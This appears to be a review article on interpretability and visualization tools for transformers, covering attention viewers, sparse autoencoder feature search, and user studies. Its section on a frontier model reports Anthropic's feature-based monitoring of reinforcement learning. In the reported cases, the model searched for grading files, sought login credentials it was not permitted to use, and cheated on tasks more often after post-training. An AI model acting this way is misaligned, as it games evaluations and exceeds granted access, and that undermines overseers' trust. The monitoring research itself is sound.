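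Another display shows interactions between pairs of tokens. The usual way to measure an interaction is to compute second derivatives, but this took too much memory for the larger models. Li and colleagues instead add up Hao's attention attributions over all heads for each pair. This is much less demanding, but it measures links between tokens, which are not quite the same as interactions. Two words can jointly affect a prediction because a third token attends to both, even if neither attends to the other.

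### Three cases and three untested remedies

In the first case, a researcher used the tool to study invented names in the output of PEGASUS, an encoder-decoder model that writes one-sentence summaries of news articles. Earlier studies had found that over 30% of the names and other entities in its summaries were not supported by the article. The model had often expanded a first name or surname into a full name. Compared with truthful names, the invented ones depended more on words like "the" and had more negative attributions. Their attributions were also spread more evenly over the article, which gave them higher entropy.

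Li and colleagues suggest filtering out names whose attributions have high entropy. They didn't try this, and they don't report how often the pattern occurred. The filter would have to allow for length, because the maximum entropy rises from 4.6 for 100 tokens to 6.2 for 500. It would also have to work better than a simpler filter based on the probabilities the model gives to names, which wouldn't need any attributions. Li and colleagues point out that their finding agrees with earlier work in which models gave invented names lower probabilities.

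The second case was an English-to-Chinese translation model with 6 layers of 8 heads. Only a few heads had high importance scores. The important encoder heads attended to neighbouring words, words in the same sentence, or words with similar meanings. Important cross-attention heads linked a Chinese word to its English equivalent or to the sentence that contained it. Li and colleagues suggest pruning the other heads or building the patterns into the model, but they did neither here. The case also provides little evidence about scale, because the model has 144 heads across the encoder, decoder and cross-attention, the same number as the smaller BERT.

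GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, was the largest of the three models. Its prompt included a few worked examples, and it answered multiple-choice questions by selecting the answer that gave the question and answer together the lowest perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. One question was what people who postpone work have to do to finish on time. The model chose "antedate" instead of "hasten". The interaction score with "postpone" was high for "antedate" and low for "hasten". Li and colleagues suggest that the worked examples help the model find a concept it has already learned, but that the answer still depends on word associations from pretraining.

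That may be right, but one wrong answer can't establish it. Replacing "postpone" with "put off" would show whether the choice depended on that word, and changing the worked examples would test the other half of the hypothesis. Another possible cause is the tokenizer, which splits "antedate" into two pieces. If the second piece is easy to predict after the first, that piece lowers the average surprise for the whole text.

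### Parts that a grid of heads leaves out

Many recent models have a structure that none of these views can show. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The output is a weighted sum over the chosen experts:

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is the weight that the router gives it. OLMoE-1B-7B has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and uses 8 per token, which allows about 4.4 billion combinations in a single layer. JetMoE-8B also routes tokens through different parts of its attention layers, so a fixed grid of heads no longer shows what ran for a given token.

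*MoEXViz* (Raman, Bajamal and Rawassizadeh, 2026) presents a viewer for such models. It shows one grid of experts per layer, shaded by how often the router chose each expert, and users can click an expert to see the tokens it received. The team runs the models in advance and stores the results, so the viewer works in a browser without a GPU, but users can't simply type a new prompt.

In the last layer of OLMoE, 6 of the 8 most-used experts differed between biomedical and legal prompts. Two random sets of 8 experts out of 64 would differ in 7 on average, so this difference alone doesn't show specialisation. In JetMoE 1 of 2 differed, and in DeepSeek-MoE-16B 2 of 6, which is also less than random choice would give. Raman and colleagues used only five prompts per subject and don't treat the result as established. They didn't compare two sets of prompts on the same subject, which would show how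 much the top experts vary even when the subject stays the same.

### From heads to features

A head's attention weights show where information came from, but not what it was. Looking at single neurons doesn't help much either, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Newer tools therefore tend to display sparse autoencoder features.

For a hidden state x from one layer, the autoencoder computes the feature activations z and the rebuilt state x̂:

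z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The language model itself stays frozen while the autoencoder learns to minimise a loss such as

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the hidden state, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises the sum of the activations. Suppose x is (1.2, 1.6) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild x exactly from the first two directions with activations of 1.2 and 1.6, or from the third alone with an activation of 2. The second term is 2.8λ for the pair but only 2λ for the single direction, so training favours the single direction. A concept that regularly pushes hidden states towards (0.6, 0.8) therefore gets its own feature.

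To label a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and usually ask a language model to describe what the texts have in common. Users can then search for features by description, which they can't do with heads. They also have far more features than heads to look through. Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, has 208 heads, while a set of autoencoders with 16,384 features for each of its 26 layers has 425,984 features.

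### Searching for a concept

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptViz*, built a tool around those autoencoders. The user works through six steps:

1. **Describe a concept.** The user types a query, and a language model suggests clearer wording.
2. **Choose a layer.** The tool compares the query with every feature's description and finds the 10, 100 and 1,000 closest. It ranks the layers by how many of these features each contains, then averages the three ranks. A layer that comes first, fourth and fourth has an average rank of 3.
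3. **Find a feature.** A UMAP of the descriptions shows the layer's features in labelled clusters, with a red pin for the query.
4. **Check the description.** The tool lists the words that the feature makes more or less likely, and plots example texts by how strongly they activate the feature and how well they match its description.
5. **Try new text.** The user types a sentence and sees which tokens activate the feature.
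6. **Steer the output.** The tool adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the hidden states while the model writes, and shows the results for several strengths side by side.

The map in step 3 is easy to misread because it places features by their descriptions, not by their directions in the model. Two features with similar descriptions appear close together even if the model uses them differently, and a feature with a wrong description appears in the wrong place.

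In one case, an expert searched for "plant" and chose feature 983 in layer 4, described as "references to plants and plant-related topics". The plot in step 4 included a text that strongly activated the feature but matched the description poorly, because "plant" meant a factory. The feature therefore seems to respond largely to the word, whatever it means. The expert then steered the model as it continued a sentence about walking into a beautiful garden. Strengthening the feature produced more mentions of plants, and suppressing it moved the text towards emotions and the surroundings.

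The factory text is more informative than the steering test because it corrected the automatic description. The steering test shows that the direction affects the output, but its garden prompt makes plants likely anyway, and the paper gives no results for a random direction of the same length. A prompt about a car factory would have better separated the word from its botanical meaning.

In another case, an expert searched for superheroes and found feature 6610 in layer 11. The tool then found three other features that responded to "Superman" and "Batman". One, feature 12945, responded to texts with nothing obvious in common. Another responded to film franchises such as Harry Potter, but not to Hercules or the legendary Chinese hero Sun Wukong. Typing in a few counterexamples like these takes seconds and narrows the description of a feature considerably, but it can't show how the feature behaves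 on ordinary text.

ConceptViz stayed responsive in tests with up to a million features, and most of the computation went into building the map beforehand. Other tools use variations of this approach. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEfarer, which directs users to features that correlate with a classifier's predictions and errors. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) uses a map with several levels, so users can start from a few landmark features and open the region around each one.

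### When the description is wrong

The map by Marcílio-Jr and Eler also shows how automatic descriptions can fail. To get descriptions for 36,864 features, they sent a language model example texts in which double angle brackets marked the active token. Several of the descriptions mention these brackets. One feature, for instance, supposedly captures short interface commands "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". The paper then lists such markers among the concepts found on the map. Some of the original texts may contain them, but the language model was probably describing the markup in its prompt.

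Researchers often check descriptions with a second language model, or even the same one. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, try to put a person back into this process. Their tool shows descriptions from three language models, highlights where they agree, and gives three scores for each. The scores measure, for example, whether a model that has only the description can pick out the texts that activate the feature. Users then diagnose each feature in three stages:

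1. They compare features with similar directions, to find pairs that divide one concept arbitrarily.
2. They judge whether the descriptions match the texts that activate the feature.
3. If the descriptions don't match, they decide whether the language models missed a surface pattern such as a prefix, missed a topic or tone, or had no pattern to find because the feature responds to unrelated texts.

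The first stage catches errors that nobody would notice by looking at one feature alone. In Gemma-2-9b, one feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state". Another feature responded only to "state". Both had reasonable descriptions, yet someone who used the first feature to detect all words with that prefix would miss "state", which is very common.

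The 16,384 features are too many to inspect by hand, so a classifier learns from the user's labels and labels the rest. Three experts each spent about two hours on the features of one layer of Gemma-2-9b and labelled 85 to 106 of them by hand, less than 1% of the total. After the classifier had labelled the others, 45–51% of the features were classified as well explained and 43–46% as responding to unrelated texts. Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the autoencoder, in which case better prompts for the descriptions would help little.

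The percentages should be treated with caution because nearly all of the totals come from the classifier, which scored poorly against a reference set. Kim and colleagues compared the labels with those for 233 features, which one of them had labelled with help from a language model. They used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories. The experts' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The classifier probably does better on other features, because the reference set contains many difficult ones. Combining the three experts raised the score to 0.62, but every feature in the reference set had a label from at least one of them, so this score measures hand labelling, not the classifier.

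The tool's default settings may also help explain why about half the features passed. The tool rejects any feature whose average score is below 0.35, a threshold that Kim and colleagues chose partly because it roughly balances the accepted and rejected groups. The experts also disagreed about the rarer failures. One expert flagged 70 features whose descriptions missed a surface pattern, while another flagged 1,187.

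Even so, the experts were better than the scores at finding features with no pattern. Labelling by fixed score thresholds identified only 10% of such features in the reference set and rated 58% of them well explained, while the experts' sessions identified 67–87%. Filtering features by automatic scores alone is therefore likely to keep many meaningless ones.

### Inspection during distributed training

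All of these tools load a finished model, or data extracted from one. Watching a large model while it trains is harder because the model is spread over many GPUs, and even one layer's attention heads may be split among several. Copying all the hidden states to one place isn't realistic. In Llama 3.1 405B, each hidden state has 16,384 numbers, so at two bytes per number the model's 126 layers produce about 4 megabytes per token. A training step on a million tokens would produce about 4 terabytes.

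*MegatronApp* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of extensions to Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's software for distributed training. One of them, MegaScope, captures only the layers, tokens and quantities that users select, stores them without making training wait, and compresses them into summaries such as the maximum and the mean. Its interface shows attention heatmaps for single heads, a PCA map of hidden states, and the most probable next tokens. Users can also add noise to a layer or flip random bits to see how this affects the model.

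Selecting data before copying it is sensible, but each summary has to suit the quantity it summarizes. Each row of attention weights adds up to 1, so the mean weight for a text of n tokens is always 1/n, whatever the head does. The maximum weight doesn't distinguish a head that attends to an attention sink from one that links a pronoun to the right noun.

Zhao and colleagues present MegaScope as suitable for models with a trillion parameters. However, they don't name any model they ran it on or report how much it slowed training, so there is not yet evidence that it works at that scale.

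The other tools come with demonstrations, but on much smaller models:

| Tool | Largest model shown | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Successor to T3-Vis (2023) | GPT-2 Large | 774 million |
| ConceptViz | Gemma-2-2b | 2.6 billion |
| Marcílio-Jr and Eler's map | SmolLM2 | 135 million |
| DECODE | Gemma-2-9b, one layer | 9.2 billion |
| MoEXViz | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 16.4 billion, with 2.8 billion active per token |
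| MegaScope | none named | not given |

LensLapse also uses a small model, with 70 million parameters, as its main example. One reason for using small models is cost. Another is that outside researchers can't read the hidden states of a model whose weights a company keeps private.

### Use on a frontier model

The best public evidence from a frontier model comes from Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used the autoencoder's features to monitor reinforcement learning.

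People looked at the data only at the end of this process. An automated pipeline first picked out features for concepts such as deception and cheating on a task. Anthropic then regularly sampled transcripts from training and recorded each feature's highest activation. It flagged a transcript if that value was in the top 1% relative to a comparison set. Another model grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded harmless ones, such as fiction about deception. Researchers then read the most worrying groups. In one of these transcripts, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched for files about how its task would be graded.

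Some such filter is unavoidable. If a monitor used 100 unrelated features, and 1% of ordinary transcripts exceeded the threshold for each, about 63% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one. Anthropic's examples show that the pipeline can find real problems, but not how many others it missed.

The researchers' display would look familiar to a user of the older tools. It shows one transcript with shaded tokens, beside the texts that most strongly activate the feature and the words the feature promotes. But it shows features instead of attention heads, and software chooses which example to open.

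Anthropic's experiments also show how a feature's name can mislead. In one transcript, the model was searching for login credentials it had no permission to use, and researchers steered it with a feature for unsafe and risky code. Suppressing the feature made the model do the task in an ordinary way. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model more often stopped and refused. A researcher who saw only that the feature was active could not have told whether it was increasing or reducing the searching.

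Anthropic had less success comparing the model before and after post-training, the fine-tuning stage that follows pretraining. Cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour had become more common, but the researchers struggled to trace the increase to particular features. A feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training, so a rise or fall in its activation didn't have a fixed meaning. In some cases, they found a likely cause by searching the training data for phrases or commands that appeared in the unwanted behaviour.

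## Have patterns found by eye led to better models?

One way to test an inspection tool is to build a pattern someone noticed with it into a model and see whether the model improves. The T3-Vis developers did this for text summarization.

The patterns came from BERTSum, a version of BERT fine-tuned to summarize news articles by selecting their most informative sentences. Researchers in Li and colleagues' group opened the attention heads with the highest importance scores, clicked on tokens to see where they attended, and repeated this for several articles. In some of these heads, tokens tended to attend to other copies of the same word. For example, "victim" attended almost entirely to other occurrences of "victim". In others, tokens attended mostly to their own sentence or to the tokens beside them. The researchers saw the same behaviour in a summarizer based on RoBERTa, but they gave no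 counts, so these were still impressions from a few articles.

### From an impression to a rule

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Human Interpretation and Exploitation of Self-attention Patterns in Transformers*, turned this way of working into a procedure. An expanded version of the paper, *Human Guided Exploitation of Interpretable Attention Patterns in Summarization and Topic Segmentation*, added a second task, in which the model divides Wikipedia articles into sections by topic. The procedure has four steps:

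1. Rank the heads by importance. For BERTSum, the Taylor score agreed better with the measured rise in loss than two other estimates did (cosine similarity 0.83, against 0.64 and 0.60).
2. Inspect the top three heads in each layer. In a 12-layer BERT, that is 36 of the 144 heads. The team looked at five examples per task, which took less than an hour.
3. State each pattern as a rule that is either true or false for any two tokens, such as "token j comes directly before token i".
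4. Measure how much of each head's attention follows the rule over the whole validation set.

For a text of n tokens, the measure in step 4 is

(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · [the rule holds for i and j]

where aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j, and the bracket is 1 if the rule holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the three tokens of a short text give attention of 0, 0.9 and 0.8 to the previous token. The first is 0 because the first token has no predecessor. The head's share for this text is (0 + 0.9 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.57, and its final score is the average over all texts.

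The same share of attention can be high for one rule and low for another. In an article with 20 sentences of 25 tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives 5% of it to the token's own sentence but only 0.2% to the previous token. Li and colleagues therefore compare each head with the average head on the same rule. The first version of the paper recommends a t-test, which is lenient because even a tiny excess over the average would be statistically significant with 13,368 validation articles. The expanded version uses a stricter threshold of three standard deviations.

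As written, the rule for repeated words also fails to exclude a token's attention to itself, so a head in which every token attended only to itself would get a perfect score.

### Building the rules into models

In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, each with 6 layers of 8 heads. Four heads in each layer followed the rules (repeated words, same sentence, previous token, next token), and the other four learned freely.

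For the repeated-word and same-sentence rules, a mask sets the weight of every forbidden link to 0, but the head can still learn how to divide its attention among the permitted links. If a token's scores are 2, 1 and 0 and the rule forbids the second link, the other two weights become 0.88 and 0.12. Words that occur only once are exempt from the repeated-word mask. The two neighbour rules leave the head nothing to learn, because the neighbour gets all the weight.

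In another experiment, the team put the rules back into BERTSum. Choosing which existing heads to overwrite would have required a long search, so they added a small attention layer with four new heads to each of the model's 12 layers. For comparison, they trained a version with the added layers but no rules.

| Model | Test | Without patterns | With patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers, 8 heads | CNN/DM news, ROUGE-1 | 40.50 | 41.42 |
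| 6 layers, 8 heads | New York Times, ROUGE-1 | 45.86 | 47.11 |
| 6 layers, 8 heads | WikiSection topics, F1 | 0.671 | 0.727 |
| BERTSum with added layers | CNN/DM news, ROUGE-1 | 42.34 | 42.58 |
| BERTSum with added layers | New York Times, ROUGE-1 | 48.56 | 48.74 |

ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with one that a person wrote. *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders* (Liu and Lapata, 2019), which introduced BERTSum, reports that taking the first three sentences of every CNN/DM article scores 40.42, while choosing sentences by consulting the reference summary scores 52.59. The plain small model was therefore hardly better than taking the first three sentences, and adding the patterns moved it a full point above that baseline. A variant with 12 heads per layer and BERT's input vectors scored 41.49, about the same as TinyBERT (41.43), a small model trained to imitate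 BERT. On the New York Times articles, TinyBERT scored 0.74 higher than the variant.

The improvement in BERTSum is much less convincing. The unmodified model scored 42.33 on CNN/DM, so the added layers alone did not raise the score, and the patterns added about a quarter of a point. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) found that when two systems differ by less than 0.5 ROUGE-1 on this data set, the difference has almost no correlation with how people would rank them. On the New York Times articles, the unmodified model scored 48.37, so the added layers alone account for half the gain.

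Summarizers often also use trigram blocking, which skips a sentence if it shares three consecutive words with one already selected. With trigram blocking, the patterns raised BERTSum's score on CNN/DM only from 42.97 to 43.07. Liu and Lapata report a score of 43.25 for the original BERTSum, without the patterns.

### What each pattern contributed

Li and colleagues also trained the small model with different combinations of rules. The table shows the change from the plain model.

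| Rules applied | ROUGE-1, CNN/DM | ROUGE-1 with trigram blocking | F1, WikiSection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated words | +0.03 | +0.67 | +0.051 |
| Same sentence | +0.05 | +0.20 | 0.000 |
| Previous and next token | −0.16 | −0.13 | −0.002 |
| Repeated words and same sentence | +0.84 | +0.84 | +0.047 |
| All | +0.92 | +0.86 | +0.056 |

In the first column, each pattern adds little on its own, and combining "repeated words" with "same sentence" produces most of the gain. Li and colleagues suggest that this pair lets the model favour sentences whose words occur often in the article, much as older search and summarization methods do by counting words.

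This is less clear in the other two columns, where the repeated-word rule alone gives more than three quarters of the full gain with trigram blocking and nine tenths on WikiSection. One possible reason is that sentences full of frequent words tend to resemble each other. A model that favours such sentences would select near-duplicates unless something else, such as trigram blocking, removed them.

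BERTSum's sentence markers could also explain the gain. The model places a marker before every sentence and uses the marker's final hidden state to decide whether to select the sentence. These markers are all copies of one token, so the repeated-word rule, as written, makes them attend to one another. The same-sentence head could gather each sentence's content in its marker, and the repeated-word head could then compare the markers across the article. Exempting the markers from the rule would show how much of the gain comes from attention between them.

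### Does the interface deserve the credit?

The patterns clearly helped the small models, but it is less clear that finding them with T3-Vis mattered. The only control in the paper and its appendices is the version of BERTSum with added layers and no rules. That control rules out extra parameters as the cause, but other restrictions might have worked equally well.

In an article of 20 equally long sentences, the same-sentence mask blocks 95% of the links between tokens, which leaves a small model much less to learn. Li and colleagues don't report testing a mask that blocks a random 95%, which would show whether the sentence boundaries matter or only the sparsity. They also didn't try patterns from low-ranking heads, which would have tested whether the importance heatmap helped them find the right places to look. They didn't try an automatic search over simple rules either, though they acknowledge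 that software could take over the discovery step.

Some of the patterns were also already known. In *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, which appeared a year before T3-Vis, Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) built positional patterns from published analyses of attention into translation models. They fixed seven of the eight heads in each encoder layer, including one for the previous token and one for the next. With only 133,000 Vietnamese–English sentence pairs for training, this raised BLEU from 26.15 to 29.16. A model with a single learned head per layer and no fixed ones scored 25.03, so the gain didn't come from having fewer heads to train. With large amounts of German–English data, the fixed patterns brought no consistent benefit.

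The repeated-word rule is the best candidate for a real discovery made with T3-Vis, and it contributed the most. But a repeated-word pattern, such as "victim" attending to "victim", would be just as visible in BertViz or a plain heatmap. The importance ranking may have saved time by leaving fewer heads to inspect, but nobody timed the same search without it.

### Hard-wired patterns in generative models

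The closest parallel in generative models used ordinary attention heatmaps rather than a special interface. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, trained an 8-layer transformer with one head per layer on strings from artificial languages. The heatmaps showed that in layer 5, each token attended to whatever had followed earlier occurrences of the last two tokens. If a text contains "the old man" twice and "the old dog" once, and then "the old" appears again, such a head attends to "man", "man" and "dog". Earlier research had described similar heads that match one token instead of two.

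A heatmap can't show whether a model uses what an attention head collects, so Akyürek and colleagues tested this directly. They could recover the relative frequencies of short token sequences more easily from the hidden states of transformers than from those of other architectures, though this wasn't true of the raw counts. A large transformer's predictions were also closer to those of a simple model that counts three-token sequences than to the true rules of the language.

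The researchers then wrote the pattern as a fixed rule that spreads attention evenly over all matches, and added heads for matches of one, two and three tokens to language models with 340 million parameters. Perplexity fell from 16.96 to 15.82 (6.7%) for a transformer of equal size, and it also fell for two models of other types. In one of those two, heads that matched only a single token produced about a quarter of the gain. This is some evidence that the specific pattern matters, although the main comparisons don't include heads with an arbitrary rule.

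Built-in patterns seem to help most when a model has had little chance to learn them. The gains were large for translation with little data and for summarizers trained from scratch. They were small or absent for BERTSum and for translation with plenty of data. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that models of this size are not good at learning such heads from ordinary text. Whether a much larger model would still benefit is an open question.

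In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, a separate group (Li, Tai and colleagues, 2026) ran the kind of controls that the summarization study lacks, but no one looked for patterns by eye. Halfway through training a language model, their method selects the heads whose attention varies least between texts and freezes each at its average pattern. Freezing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 0.77% in a model with 124 million parameters and by 0.51% in one with a billion, and made the remaining training steps about 6–7% faster. The main benefit was speed, although the smaller model also became better at one narrow task, recalling many pairs of associated items.

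In the controls, choosing the right heads mattered more than choosing the right pattern. Freezing randomly chosen heads nearly doubled the increase in perplexity. With the same heads, random preferences for certain positions and distances raised perplexity by less than 0.8%, compared with 0.66% for the measured averages. The exact form of a positional pattern may therefore not matter much. The controls provide little evidence about the repeated-word rule, because a frozen pattern can't depend on which words a text contains.

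Rules that depend on the words can be found automatically too. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) gave a language model summaries of each head's strongest attention weights and asked it to write a Python program that reproduces them from the text alone. Producing programs for all 1,664 heads of four models cost about $150. They scored each program by its overlap with the real attention:

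Σ min(aᵢⱼ, âᵢⱼ) / Σ max(aᵢⱼ, âᵢⱼ)

where âᵢⱼ is the program's weight. If a token's real weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the program predicts 1 and 0, the overlap is 0.8 / 1.2, or 0.67. Unlike the share that Li and colleagues used for BERTSum, this score penalizes a rule that covers too many links. With the best program for each head, it averaged 69% for GPT-2 and 79% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

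Hayes and colleagues then replaced real heads with programs. When they used programs from the wrong category, perplexity rose more than tenfold before they had replaced a tenth of the heads, so the pattern did matter here. With the right programs, replacing a quarter of the heads still raised perplexity by 16% on average in the best case. In TinyLlama, deleting those heads did no more damage than replacing them, probably because many were attention sinks. The researchers put the programs into trained models that had already learned to work with the original heads. Training a new model with the best programs built in from the start would be a closer test of whether automatic discovery can do what the researchers did by eye.

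## What have user studies shown about usefulness?

Testing a tool requires watching people use it and recording what they get right, because building a pattern into a model tests only the pattern. Most studies of tools for inspecting transformers have instead recorded users' opinions, which are easier to collect and usually favourable.

### Reactions to a demonstration

For the T3-Vis focus group, Li and colleagues recruited 20 researchers who regularly worked with pretrained transformers. They presented the design, demonstrated the tool on one example, and collected comments throughout. Participants praised the display of attention on long documents and the saliency map, which they thought gave useful clues about how the model reached its decision. They were less sure about the projection, because it loses information, and they wanted the interface to handle large data sets better. At the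 end, a few said they would like to try T3-Vis on their own data.

The participants' doubts are more informative than their praise. People can often spot a weakness in a design without using it, and the worry about projections was well founded. But they can't tell from a demonstration whether a saliency map's clue is correct, or whether sorting the examples by loss would have revealed the same error sooner. The presenters also chose the example. Li and colleagues don't report how many participants made each comment, so the praise could have come from 15 people or from four.

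Ten people tried Attention Flows, a tool that compares a pretrained BERT with a fine-tuned copy. Three were academic researchers in natural language processing, and seven were crowd workers who said they had studied computer science. They read a short explanation, explored some sentence pairs freely, and answered a survey. One researcher understood the display without reading the instructions, another found the central view rather complex, and the third liked the colours that separate the two models. Some crowd workers couldn't see the purpose of certain interactions.

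All seven crowd workers concluded that the fine-tuned model attended better to task-relevant details, but they gave different reasons, such as its handling of numbers, of verbs and objects, or of medium-sized sentences. Nobody checked whether any of these differences held beyond the sentences on the screen. The designers also don't mention hiding which model was fine-tuned, and participants who knew would expect that model to look better. Swapping the two labels for half the participants would have shown how much that expectation influenced their conclusions.

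### Using the tool without a comparison

Twelve computer science students tested ConceptViz, which helps users search for sparse autoencoder features. All of them had taken part in research on language models and already knew something about sparse autoencoders. Each session lasted about 80 minutes. After 20 minutes of training, participants had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions", then another 20 to find and validate a feature for a concept of their choice. They spent the rest of the session on a questionnaire and an interview.

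Twelve people rated the tool on ten questions, using a scale from 1 to 5. Of their 120 ratings, 116 were "agree" or "strongly agree" and the other four were neutral. Average ratings ranged from 4.33 (ease of learning) to 4.67 (the workflow and willingness to use the tool again). Ratings this uniform can't show which parts of the tool are worth keeping. The six main components all averaged between 4.42 and 4.58, so one participant changing one answer by two points could have moved a component from the bottom of that range to the top.

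The interviews were more useful. One student complained that the map didn't separate the features relevant to a query clearly enough from the rest, and suggested that the projection take the query into account. The same student said steering the output sometimes took several attempts to show anything meaningful. Another wanted the tool to recommend more explanations and representative sentences automatically, especially for complicated features.

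The "negative emotions" task could have produced a much better measure than the ratings. The team doesn't report which features the students chose, how long they took, or whether they agreed. If all 12 had picked the same feature, and it had responded to negative emotions in new texts, that would have been decent evidence that the search works. A second group using only a text search over the feature descriptions would have shown whether the maps and linked views helped. The study of DECODE, described earlier, went further in one respect by comparing its three experts' labels with a reference set.

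### Attention highlights for medical experts

In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by type, such as systematic review or randomised trial. They saw the label that XLNet, a transformer, had predicted and the probability it gave. The abstract appeared either as plain text, for comparison, or with attention weights shown by background shading, the darkness of the type, or the length of bars under the words. These weights came from the last layer and were averaged over all heads.

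After each article, the experts rated how helpful the highlighted words and the predicted probability had been, from 1 to 5. The highlights scored poorly. For systematic reviews, the shaded background averaged 2.58 and the bars 1.75, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. The choice of display therefore mattered, but even the shaded background scored below the middle of the scale. The predicted probability averaged more than 4 for every type of article, whichever display accompanied it.

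The bars did worst, although people can usually compare lengths more precisely than shades. The experts may not have needed that precision. Someone skimming an abstract wants to know where to look, and shading shows that without adding a second row of marks to read.

Workload questionnaires gave mixed results. On a scale where higher means more mental demand, the experts averaged 37.2 with the shaded background and 46.1 with plain text. Yet they rated their own performance highest with plain text (61.6, against 55.3 with shading) and were slightly less frustrated with it. With five people and standard deviations of up to about 30, these differences are too uncertain to support firm conclusions. Carvallo and colleagues suggest that plain text scored well because the experts were used to the ordinary interface.

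The study doesn't report whether highlights made the experts more accurate, and any improvement would have been hard to detect. XLNet was right on about 97% of its test articles, so an expert who just copied its labels would have done very well. If the 1,000 articles in the study were similar, the model got about 30 of them wrong, spread over four displays. An explanation could have helped most on those 30, by making an expert doubt a wrong label. A better test would include more of the model's mistakes.

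The low ratings also apply only to explanations made by averaging attention across all heads. This average mixes heads that collect useful information with heads that attend to a sink, so a better attention score might have produced more helpful highlights.

### Learning how transformers work

The two largest comparisons of transformer visualizations tested how well they teach. In one, published in 2026, Cho and colleagues randomly divided 90 people who knew little about generative AI into three equal groups. One group used Transformer Explainer, another read a popular blog post, and the third watched a popular video series, each for up to 45 minutes. Participants then answered seven multiple-choice questions from memory, on topics such as why attention has several heads.

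The Transformer Explainer group answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, significantly more than either of the other groups (p = 0.021 for both comparisons). The evidence is a little weaker than it looks because Cho and colleagues used one-sided tests, which checked only whether their tool was better. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, to about 0.04. The researchers also excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, mostly for not engaging with the material. One of the checks used for these exclusions asked about details of the assigned resource, so if those questions were harder for one resource, the remaining groups would no longer be fully comparable.

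Still, some of the detailed results suggest that interaction helped. The tool's users did better than the blog readers on how the model turns probabilities into a choice of token, which they could explore by moving sliders. They did less well on the feed-forward network, the only topic without an interactive element of its own. In open comments, 26 of the 30 named interactivity as one of the most helpful features.

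The video group rated its own understanding about as highly as the Transformer Explainer group did, but scored no better on the quiz than the blog group. Cho and colleagues call this a possible case of "illusory understanding", in which a smooth explanation feels clear but people learn little from it. If they had relied on self-ratings, as the ConceptViz team did, they would have concluded that the video taught about as much as the tool.

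Lincroft and colleagues then compared Transformer Explainer with their own tool, PatchLens, which shows non-experts a logit-lens grid and lets them drag a hidden state from one prompt into another. For example, moving a state from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum can make the model answer "Paris" instead of "Rome". The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the tools and analysed data from 61 participants, 32 with PatchLens and 29 with Transformer Explainer. After using their assigned tool, participants answered 13 questions about how language models generate text.

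The PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers and the Transformer Explainer group 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. PatchLens may therefore be considerably worse at teaching this material or about as good, but it is unlikely to be much better. One question used the word "weights", which only Transformer Explainer taught, and dropping that question reduced the gap to 0.91. The Transformer Explainer group was also more interested in learning about AI at the start, but a gap remained after adjusting for differences between the groups.

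Other measures favoured PatchLens. Its users rated the mental demand at a median of 7 out of 10, against 8 for Transformer Explainer. The effect size (Cliff's delta) was −0.38, which means that in a random pair with one person from each group, the PatchLens user was 38 percentage points more likely to have given the lower rating than the higher one. Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Many of these prompts were variations on examples in the tutorial. For instance, one unit shows that a model has no information about a favourite colour it was supposedly given earlier, and a participant tried the same with a favourite pet.

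The lower demand did not come with more accurate judgements by users of how much they had learned. PatchLens users rated their understanding at 3.45 out of 5 and answered 57% of the questions correctly. Transformer Explainer users rated theirs at 3.30 and answered 67% correctly. The difference in self-ratings could easily be due to chance, but the ratings gave no sign that Transformer Explainer users knew more.

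Neither study asked participants to find out what was wrong with a model. Someone can learn what a query and a key are without knowing why a classifier puts job advertisements under sport. A workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran before designing PatchLens came closer to research practice. Thirteen philosophy graduate students worked through a logit-lens tutorial in a programming notebook and then explored questions of their own. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting, but the students had difficulty designing tests of what they saw. One noticed that after "pilot:" in a list of gendered word pairs, several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly before the model predicted the start of what was probably "copilot", but was not sure how to "use this to draw firm conclusions". Another generated so many variations of a prompt that there were too many graphs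 to look at.

### Confidence and accuracy

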